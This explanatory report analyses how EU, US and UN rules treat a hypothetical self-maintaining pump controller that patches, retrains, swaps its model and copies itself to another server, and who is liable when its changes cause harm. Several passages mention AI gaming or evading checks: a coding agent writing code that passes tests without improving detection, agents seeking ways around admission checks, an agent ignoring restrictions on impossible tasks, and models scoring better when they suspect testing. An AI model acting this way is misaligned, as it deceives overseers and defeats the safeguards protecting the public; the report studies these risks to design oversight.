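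The firm may not need to win that argument, because the definition excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. It is harder to determine how specific the plan must be, since the Act sets no minimum level of detail. A firm that declares at the outset that the controller may rewrite any of its code could claim to have foreseen every patch, but Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them, and nobody can assess an unlimited set of rewrites. A credible plan would specify which files the controller may edit, which tests each patch must pass and how far accuracy may move. The weakness is that, under internal control, the firm judges its own plan, and no outsider has to read it until a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) decides to inspect it.

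### The amended dates

The Act's rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
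| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses, including water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

If the firm sells its first controller before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals that the European Parliament and Council added, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

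This arrangement suits a product that changes only when its maker decides to change it, but a self-maintaining controller could end its own exemption. If it replaced its underlying model in January 2028, the firm might become subject to the full set of high-risk duties without having made any decision. The firm would also struggle to argue that it had planned the change, because an exempt controller may never have had a conformity assessment in which to record a plan. A firm that wants to keep the exemption therefore has a reason to block large repairs, or at least to require an engineer's consent for them.

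### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

A motor-driven pump is machinery in the ordinary sense, so the controller may also fall under the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of higher-risk products that an outside body must assess under that law. One is vehicle lifts, and two concern AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. For machinery with built-in systems, the outside body assesses only the AI.

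The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which can be read in two ways. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep changing in use, so a camera system that a manufacturer trained once and then froze would not need outside assessment. The broad reading covers any safety system whose behaviour came from training, because nobody programmed that behaviour line by line. An argument for the narrow reading is that "evolving" would otherwise add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Supporters of the broad reading can point to the word "partially" and to the fact that a frozen model can also make errors its maker did not anticipate.

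The pump controller's fault detector is self-evolving on either reading, because it retrains in service. If it also ensures a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The coding agent's status is less clear, because it changes the controller's behaviour by writing ordinary code. That code may contain no machine learning, even though a machine-learning model wrote it.

The Omnibus left this list of six categories unchanged but altered how the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act interact. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act, including Article 43(4), does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, as well as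 its rules on quality management and monitoring after sale.

The Commission is not required to carry over Article 43, so the exception for predetermined learning may not apply to machinery. Machinery makers will instead rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of substantial modification, which CERRE describes as similar to the Blue Guide's. Under the Blue Guide, a change is generally substantial if the maker's original risk assessment did not cover it, it makes the product more hazardous and it requires extra safeguards. That test looks more lenient than the AI Act's for repairs that affect documentation or data but do not make the machine more dangerous.

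The controller could count both as machinery and as a safety component in water supply under Annex III, and the Omnibus does not resolve this overlap. For Section A products in that position, it requires the provider to follow the procedure in the product law, but it has no matching rule for Section B. The firm could argue that the move to Section B frees it from Article 43(4), while an authority could answer that Annex III applies independently. The answer matters because the firm may need an outside assessor under the Machinery Regulation but may assess the controller itself under Annex III.

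### Security updates

When a security flaw needs patching, checking the change conflicts with making it quickly. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, has its own definition of substantial modification. CERRE notes that this definition has the same structure as the AI Act's, covering changes after sale that affect compliance with essential requirements or modify the purpose for which the maker assessed the product.

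Draft Commission guidance on that law applies the definition to software updates. According to CERRE's summary, the main consideration is whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. An assessor would check whether the update opens a new way into the product, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. A patch that only closes a security hole should therefore count as routine, but one that closes it by sending the controller's traffic through a new outside service might not.

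Passing this test also helps under the AI Act, but only with cybersecurity. The Omnibus added a rule to the AI Act that high-risk systems meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. There is no such rule for accuracy or human oversight. If the controller fixed a flaw by disabling the remote connection that engineers use to supervise it, the patch might improve security and still be a substantial modification under the AI Act.

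### The five repairs

The table assumes that the controller is high-risk under Annex III and that Article 43(4) applies to it.

| Repair | Fresh assessment? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Restart a crashed process | No | Nothing |
| (b) Patch a security flaw | Probably not, if the patch is narrow | Whether a plan can cover code that nobody has yet written |
| (c) Retrain the fault detector | No, within documented limits | How much an unplanned shift in accuracy matters |
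| (d) Swap the underlying model | Probably yes | Whether a plan can cover a model that did not exist at the time |
| (e) Copy itself to a second server | Probably not, if the server is equivalent | Whether copying is a "change to an AI system" at all |

The Blue Guide treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, so repair (b) may be lawful without any plan if the patch is small. But somebody has to establish that the patch is small before the controller installs it. An automatic classifier could do this, though the provider remains answerable if the classifier is wrong.

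Repairs (c) and (d) resemble two cases CERRE discusses, in which a retailer uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants. In the first, the retailer periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. In the second, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. CERRE does not declare either change substantial. For the model replacement, it concludes that this depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change or the exception for continued learning covers it.

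A model swap is hard to fit within either. Installing a different model is replacement, which is quite different from a system adapting how it carries out its functions. The provider could plan for a swap by fixing a set of tests that any new model must pass. But the UK institute could not tell how far newer models scored better because they suspected they were being tested, so passing a fixed set would be weak evidence that a new model does not affect the controller's compliance.

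Repair (e) shows the limits of product law most clearly. An exact copy on an equivalent server has the same code, purpose and assessed design as the original. Neither Article 3(23) nor Recital 128 mentions copying, and product law is generally written for makers who produce many identical units. The copy could still be a substantial modification if the new server ran a different operating system, which is one of the recital's examples, or if the original and the copy sent conflicting commands to the same pumps. The legal trigger would then be the new environment or the loss of robustness rather than the copying itself.

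The controller may also test these repairs before installing them. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that trying a new version on users of an existing service could count as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The controller avoids this difficulty if it runs a patch on a simulated pump, but not if it runs the patch for an hour on a real one.

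### CERRE's analysis and proposals

The CERRE paper also describes cases where the Act's method of comparing a changed system with an assessed baseline does not work. In one example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's surgical risk, and its score influences a second system that advises on anaesthesia and a third that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The third system's output helps the fourth allocate beds. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the downstream systems were validated on the old scores, so the ward monitor may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The overall risk has changed even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

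The same could happen inside the pump controller. A retrained fault detector might report more faults, leading the coding agent to write more patches, without breaching a plan that covers only the detector. The firm could avoid this gap by assessing the controller as one system. Where the components belong to several providers, as in the hospital, CERRE finds it unclear where the modification lies or who must respond.

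If nobody assessed a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose, there is no baseline for judging its later changes. Once such an agent can plan and use tools, it may start doing high-risk work that no operator assigned. Article 25 treats a party that changes a system's purpose as its provider, but CERRE considers that rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

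The paper asks the Commission's AI Office for guidance with several parts:

- criteria for when a change affects compliance, such as new functions that add risk or a significant shift in accuracy, bias or robustness;
- a typology that separates changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and the human oversight arrangements;
- lists of changes that do and do not normally count, modelled on EU guidance for medical software;
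- directions for agents and combined systems that lack an assessed baseline;
- closer alignment of terms such as "safety component" across EU laws.

The typology would be particularly useful for self-maintaining systems, because a provider could base their permissions on it. The controller might be allowed to edit ordinary code but not its safeguards, as in Ouroboros's second mode.

CERRE also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper. The argument also has merit on safety grounds, because a firm that fears reassessment may leave known flaws unpatched.

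Its weakness is that many small changes can add up to a large one. The paper acknowledges this and suggests periodically checking whether minor updates have together become a substantial change, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. Such a check may be excessive for a person who updates a product twice a year, but Hope, the Ouroboros agent, made nearly seven changes a day to its own code. No firm could run a conformity assessment for each of those, and comparing each version only with the previous day's would miss gradual drift. A periodic comparison with the version that the firm originally assessed would catch more of it, without adding work for every patch.

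## How do regulators approve a system's future changes in advance?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device seek approval for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA agrees, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. Vehicle regulators approve a carmaker's procedure for updating software instead of a list of updates. Aviation regulators have been stricter, and their guidance has focused on models that stop learning before they enter service. Advance approval works best for narrow systems whose errors can be counted. A general-purpose agent fits that description only when it is confined to one job.

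### The FDA's change plans

A maker must normally go back to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward when the maker expects to retrain the device's software on new data. In 2019, the FDA proposed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. Under section 360e-4 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan.

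The statute adds two safeguards. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot sell an unfinished product on the promise of a later fix. Second, the statute limits the gradual drift that many small changes can cause. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the device already on sale has a change plan, the maker of the new device may compare it only with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. A changed version qualifies only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

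A plan has three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often changes will happen, whether every device will get the same one, and whether software will make the change automatically.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It includes pass marks for each change.
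3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing will control the risks.

The pass marks have to come first because a maker that chose them after seeing the results could pass almost anything.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. Retraining on new data of the same type may qualify, and so may adding support for another brand of scanner or an updated operating system. A change to the device's intended use does not qualify. A change to the conditions or patients for which doctors may use it usually does not qualify either, because the FDA would struggle to judge the effects in advance. The review article *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is "not blanket permission for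 autonomous learning" or for unrestricted replacement of the model.

Automatic changes are possible in principle, but in its December 2024 guidance the FDA commits only to "consider" plans in which software installs its own modifications. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what the software may change. If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek to seize it or get an injunction.

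FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out that an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, so the maker must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies. This requirement is much stricter than the EU AI Act's exception for predetermined changes, under which many providers would assess their own plans.

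### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Diagnosis sometimes requires a surgical biopsy, which carries risks. The FDA (2025) received an application for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 30 June 2025 and cleared the device and its plan 130 days later, on 7 November.

Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but the program uses version 1 when the lung measurement is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the maker's staff, describes how the maker tested the update. It dates the plan to the device's original authorisation in 2024, whereas the FDA's record shows it in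 the 2025 clearance.

The new version had to meet the targets set for version 1, which were to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it (specificity). It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Test on the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
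|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 passed, but its gain in sensitivity came from detecting just three more patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. This is good evidence that the update did little or no harm on these patients, but weak evidence that it helped.

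The choice of patients is a more serious limitation. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* had already cautioned that results might not carry over to newer equipment. This is one reason the agency required the maker to collect data after sale. Repeating the old test could not remove that doubt. Reusing a test also makes it less informative, because developers learn which kinds of change pass it. One reuse does little damage, but an agent that edits itself as often as Hope would soon make a fixed set of 300 cases uninformative.

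The ten-point margin could also let a device get worse over time if its maker compared each new version only with the one before. Ten updates that each lost two points would all pass, but the device would end up 20 points worse. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this.

### Few plans, and little automation

Most AI devices are authorised without a plan for future changes. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum that identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify why so few devices had one. One plausible reason is that a plan is useful only if the maker knows at the outset what it will want to change.

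The study did not separate automatic changes from those engineers make, but automatic ones are probably rare. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after sale, reports that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation and that any later modification goes through controlled validation. Fibresolve's engineers, for example, designed version 2, tested it and locked it again.

China goes further and does not allow a medical device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A change of algorithm normally needs a new review. Retraining on new data needs one if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. This rule applies to improvements as well as declines, and the result depends heavily on sample size, because even a trivial difference is significant with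 enough test cases and a small test could miss a large difference.

### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation No. 156

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lets carmakers send out updates that no authority has seen in advance, provided an authority has approved how they manage updates. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles whose software can be updated. According to SecureWorld, it took effect in Europe in July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for other new vehicles.

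*UNECE R156*, by the software company itemis, describes two levels of approval. An authority audits the carmaker's update management system, which is its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates, and then approves each type of vehicle. The certificate for the management system lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the carmaker still follows its procedures, and can withdraw approval if it doesn't.

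For each update, the carmaker must decide whether the vehicle's approval still holds by checking whether entries in the approval file need changing, whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any altered function affects the approval. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must take it back to the authority. Otherwise, it records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

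The rules also cover installation. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. If updating while driving would be unsafe, the carmaker must prevent anyone from driving the vehicle until the update finishes. A similar rule for the pump controller would require it to keep the pumps in a safe condition, or switch them to a simpler backup controller, while it installed a patch.

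A carmaker could presumably use AI to write its updates under this scheme, since the authority audits the procedure and the carmaker remains responsible. A car that wrote and installed its own patches would be harder to fit into the scheme. Software could fill in most of the record, but the regulation requires the manufacturer to judge whether earlier tests still cover the vehicle. The scheme has an advantage over the FDA's approach because a security patch doesn't have to be described in advance. However, it requires more trust in the company, because nobody outside it has agreed to the particular change.

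The regulation covers whole vehicles, though this may change. In May 2026 a working group set up a subgroup to develop approval for separate components, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. Under such an approval, an assembler could buy a part whose update procedure an authority had already checked.

### Aviation's preference for frozen systems

Aircraft makers need approval for changes to a certified design. US rules treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or airworthiness. All other changes are major and need closer review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Neither category was written for software that alters itself between flights.

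The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the same distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers models frozen at approval but not those that learn in service. An aircraft maker can retrain a model on the ground but must treat the new version as a change to the design.

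Regulators are cautious largely because very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. For large aircraft, they expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule of thumb, demonstrating that rate through operation alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, and a substantial change the system made to itself would restart the count. Regulators therefore depend on analysis of a fixed design. They can also suspend or revoke certificates and order operators to correct a fault before an aircraft flies again.

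### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a different basis for permission, in which oversight loosens as a system builds a track record (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Since 5 October, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

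A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The system itself can stay the same from one stage to the next, while it is allowed to do more before a person reviews its work.

Samples of this size protect well against common mistakes but poorly against rare ones. If the first 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%, and after 500 it is probably below 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable for acne creams, where a bad choice usually causes irritation that stops when the patient stops the treatment, but they would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

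A patient count also measures experience rather than performance. A system earns the permission only if a poor record delays the next stage or sends the system back to an earlier one. The permission should apply only to the version that earned it. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after patient 500, the record would be for the old system, and it would be sensible to start again at full review. This gives the operator of a self-maintaining system a reason to keep large repairs rare.

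### A credit agent that edits part of itself

The closest of these cases to a self-maintaining agent is from banking and exists only in simulation. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes letting a credit agent edit its harness (its instructions, tool use and combination of routines) while the model's weights stay fixed. A reviewer can read a harness edit as a comparison of two texts, with a reason and a test result attached, but cannot read a change to millions of weights in a comparable way.

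The simulation used 23,000 invented alerts about customers and the owners behind them. At first, the correct rule was to flag any alert of a relevant type where the owner's stake was at least 25%. Partway through, a supervisor reinterpreted the rule by raising the threshold, excluding some types of alert, or requiring the stake to be calculated through a chain of companies. In each case, the old screen began flagging too many people, and the system had to find a fix.

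Each proposed edit must pass a test on past cases before it is admitted. Suppose an edit corrects b errors of the kind it targets and introduces c new ones, among n cases where that error is possible. The improvement is (b − c)/n, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero. The edit must also break no more than 0.5% of the cases the existing version gets right. The system writes the result to a tamper-evident log before it installs anything.

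A rejected edit that made the screen ignore people on formal lists shows why both conditions matter. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added four, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would also have cleared people who should have been flagged in 864 of the 6,696 cases, or 12.9%, that the screen had been getting right.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times with this test. The system proposed 7,449 edits and accepted 144, none of which increased errors on a separate set of past cases. With a weaker check that measured only whether an edit reduced the errors visible in recent work, the same system accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of those 90 runs, the final screen missed more than 10% of the people it should have flagged.

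The weaker check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. They saw the false alarms but few of the missed cases, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people. The pump controller could fail in the same way. If the utility's staff noticed every false alarm but few missed leaks, a fault detector that learned from their complaints would raise fewer and fewer alarms.

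A strict test can also block correct repairs. In the hardest set of runs, it blocked the correct repair in five of ten, because random noise made the repair appear to spoil too many cases. Doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed all ten runs without admitting any harmful change. When the past cases still carried labels from the old rule, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were the exactly correct repair. A person therefore has to write the new rule before the system can adapt to it.

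This experiment is a useful test of the admission check, but it provides little evidence about language-model agents because it included none. A simple search program proposed the edits, and a library already held the correct replacement. The finding of no harmful admissions is also weaker than it sounds, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the audit cases were nearly the same in kind as the test cases. Real agents could write edits that nobody had listed, and might look for ways around the check. The design also offers no protection if a vendor changes the model while the harness stays the same.

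US banks have little official guidance on advance approval of changes to AI systems. On 17 April 2026, federal banking agencies replaced their long-standing guidance on managing model risk and, according to Akhtyamov, excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version. The agencies also said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank that wants to use a self-editing agent has no agreed standard for what evidence would satisfy its supervisor. The exclusion doesn't make such agents unlawful, and other banking law still applies to them.

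### Which conditions make advance approval work?

| Scheme | Who may change what | Evidence | Who can end the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | The maker, for listed changes within the intended use | Tests and pass marks agreed in advance | The FDA |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The carmaker, for updates that leave the approval intact | An audited procedure and a record of each update | The approval authority |
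| Aviation | The holder of the approved design, usually with frozen models | Analysis and testing of the changed design | The aviation authority |
| Utah pilot | The AI may prescribe from a short list, with less review over time | Physicians' checks on its decisions | Presumably the state |
| Credit simulation | The agent, for its harness only | Improvement without spoiling correct cases | The bank, by restoring an earlier version |

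A narrow task matters because the assessor knows what to test. Fibresolve answers one question about one disease, so an assessor can learn a good deal from its results on 300 patients with known diagnoses. The vendor of a general coding agent has no equivalent set of cases, because its customers might use the agent to build a game or run a waterworks. Listing the agent's future changes would not help much if nobody could identify their possible consequences.

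The controller's errors can be harder to measure than they appear. A burst main is easy to count, but a fault that the controller overlooks may stay hidden for months. The engineering firm could regularly feed the controller simulated faults and record how many it misses. The firm would need to keep some of those faults secret from the coding agent, which might otherwise write code that passes the test without improving detection.

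The effects of a change have to be reversible, as well as the software itself. If a faulty patch causes a basement to flood, the controller can restore the previous day's code in seconds, but the water damage remains. A plan could require the controller to test each patch on a simulated pump, and then on one real pump with a backup, before installing it on the rest. This limits the damage a faulty patch can do during testing.

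A general-purpose agent on its own fails at least the requirement of a narrow task. A regulator could still approve a particular job for such an agent, with a fixed list of files it may edit and tests it cannot alter. Retraining the pump controller's fault detector would fit a plan like the FDA's fairly easily. Narrow security patches would better suit the approach used for vehicles, because nobody can describe a flaw before it is found. Replacing the underlying model fits either approach least well. Given the July incidents at OpenAI and the UK institute, a replacement would need limits enforced from outside the agent and a period of close human review after installation.

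## Who is responsible for a system assembled from other people's components?

In the European Union, the company that assembles an AI system and sells it under its own name is responsible for almost all of it, including components it did not make and patches it did not write. For the pump controller, that company is the engineering firm. The firm's suppliers owe it information and technical help under the AI Act, and under a new Product Liability Directive some of them may also have to compensate people the controller harms. US negligence law is less predictable, because a court may ask whether anyone could have foreseen what the controller did. Both approaches work only if a person or company can be found behind the system.

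### Three roles in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, distinguish model providers, system providers and deployers.

| Role | In the pump example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer of the open-weight model | Document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce large-scale risks such as loss of control |
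| System provider | The engineering firm | Manage risks, assess the controller before sale and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | The utility | Follow the firm's instructions, oversee the controller and keep its logs |

The firm's and the utility's duties apply if the controller is high-risk, and they start in December 2027. The coding agent's vendor is the provider of its own product but only a supplier to the firm. The cloud company fits none of the three roles.

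Supervision is divided too. The 2026 Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system, with some exceptions. The firm did not make its model, so a national authority would supervise the controller while the AI Office supervised the model.

### Becoming the provider under Article 25

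A company can also become a provider because of what it does to somebody else's system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

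The rule on changes of purpose could apply to the coding agent. If the vendor sells it for ordinary programming and the firm sets it to run a utility's pumps, the firm takes on a provider's duties for that use. The rule on names could apply to the utility if it put its own name on the controller, although the two companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply to a system that modifies itself. It covers changes by a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, and the controller is none of these. If the controller replaces its underlying model without the utility's involvement, the firm presumably remains the provider, because it built a controller that can do this. But if a utility engineer approved the replacement, an authority could argue that the utility made the modification and has become the provider.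 The utility would then have a reason to keep its engineers out of large repairs, which most need human review. The firm could reduce this risk by assessing a list of permitted models in advance, since a planned change is not a substantial modification.

When a new provider takes over, the original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system but must help its successor. Under the 2026 amendment to Article 25(2), it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. The known failure modes may be the most useful to the engineering firm. For example, a coding-agent vendor might know that its agent starts ignoring restrictions when a task looks impossible.

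However, the original provider owes none of this if it "has clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore avoid the duty with one clear sentence. Unlike the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, the exception in Article 25(2) does not mention the provider's marketing.

### What component suppliers owe

Article 25(4) fills part of this gap. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Even a vendor that has ruled out high-risk uses must make this agreement if it wants to sell to the provider.

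Developers of free and open-source components get an exception, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to publish standard documentation, such as model cards (short descriptions of how a model works and how well it performs). If the developer of the controller's sensor software had released it under an open-source licence, they would owe the firm nothing. The coding-agent vendor and the cloud company would need agreements, and so would the developer of the open-weight model if that model is general-purpose, however permissive its licence.

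This seems hard to apply to the model, because anyone can download it and its developer may never learn that a pump controller uses it. If the controller later chose a replacement in the middle of the night, the firm would need an agreement with the new supplier at that hour. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce the information and cooperation that agents require.

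### The many-hands argument

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain this division of duties. A model provider cannot anticipate risks that appear only after someone combines the model with particular tools, permissions and surroundings. The system provider knows the combination but depends on what the model provider discloses. The deployer sees the system at work but may have no technical means of monitoring or overriding it. Responsibility, control and knowledge are split among these parties, and none of them has a complete view of the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem".

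Suppose an update to the sensor software changes the units it uses to report pressure. The coding agent detects an apparent fault and rewrites the controller's code to correct it, and the pumps start running too hard. Each component did roughly what its maker intended. The Act requires providers to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. Establishing that link would be difficult here without records from several companies.

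Gardhouse and colleagues identify two further complications. When agents from different companies interact, managing the risk requires information that no single company can gather. The makers of the tools that agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act reaches them mainly through contracts. As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report.

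The law makes one company answer for a finished car, even though its parts come from hundreds of suppliers. The AI Act similarly makes the system provider responsible for an assembled agent. It is more convincing to argue that the provider may be unable to meet this responsibility than that nobody is responsible. A carmaker can test a brake against a specification, but the engineering firm has no comparable specification for everything a coding agent might write, and the vendor may not have one either. This is a prediction from the text of the Act, because the high-risk duties are not yet in force and no enforcement record exists.

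The AI Act also gives injured people no right to sue. For compensation, they have to rely on other laws.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction brought forward by one day. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

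According to the recitals to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text that went forward for adoption, software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system should count as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A firm that uses a volunteer's free code in a controller therefore has nobody to share the cost of an accident.

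The manufacturer's responsibility also continues after sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that this was within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates itself or through another company. It could therefore be liable for supplying a bad patch or for failing to supply a necessary one.

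Under the new Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, unexpected behavior is no defense for a manufacturer that designed the product to be capable of it. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the law should treat the result as a product made available on the day of the change. A controller sold in 2025 might therefore come under the Directive if it made one large repair to itself in 2027, although a court would have to settle that point.

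### A patch that floods a street

Suppose the controller finds a security flaw in the code that receives its pressure readings. The coding agent writes a patch that closes the flaw but also removes an upper limit on pressure. The controller installs the patch at two in the morning. A water main bursts and floods twelve basements, a bakery and one of the utility's pumping stations.

The householders could sue the firm under the Directive. If they showed that their claim was plausible, a court could order the firm to disclose evidence such as the update log and test results. The court would presume that the controller was defective if:

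- the firm failed to disclose relevant evidence;
- the controller broke a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Even without one of these, householders who faced excessive technical difficulty would only have to show that a defect was likely. According to the recitals, they would not have to explain how the AI system works. The firm could try to rebut any of the presumptions.

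The firm might first argue that the code was sound when it left the factory and that the controller introduced the fault later. This argument probably fails if the firm can still send updates. If the firm has given up all access, the argument is stronger, but the householders have a good answer. They could say the defect was the controller's ability to remove a pressure limit without a test, and that ability existed on the day of sale.

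The firm could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the controller was under its control. Running the patch on a simulated pump would probably have revealed the missing limit, so this defence looks weak here. It would be stronger for a fault that no existing test could detect.

The coding agent's vendor is also liable if the agent was a defective component that made the controller defective. The vendor might reply that one bad patch does not make a coding agent defective, since nobody expects a programmer to be perfect. It could also blame the controller's design, because the firm chose to let patches go live without a test. If both companies are liable, a householder can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can then argue over their shares. The firm loses its claim against a small software supplier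 if it waived that claim by contract. The firm cannot use a contract to reduce what it owes the householders.

The utility's conduct makes little difference to the householders' claim. The firm still owes them the full amount even if the utility's staff ignored an alarm. The utility could count as a manufacturer itself if it had substantially modified the controller without the firm's consent, for example by removing a test procedure, and then put it back into service.

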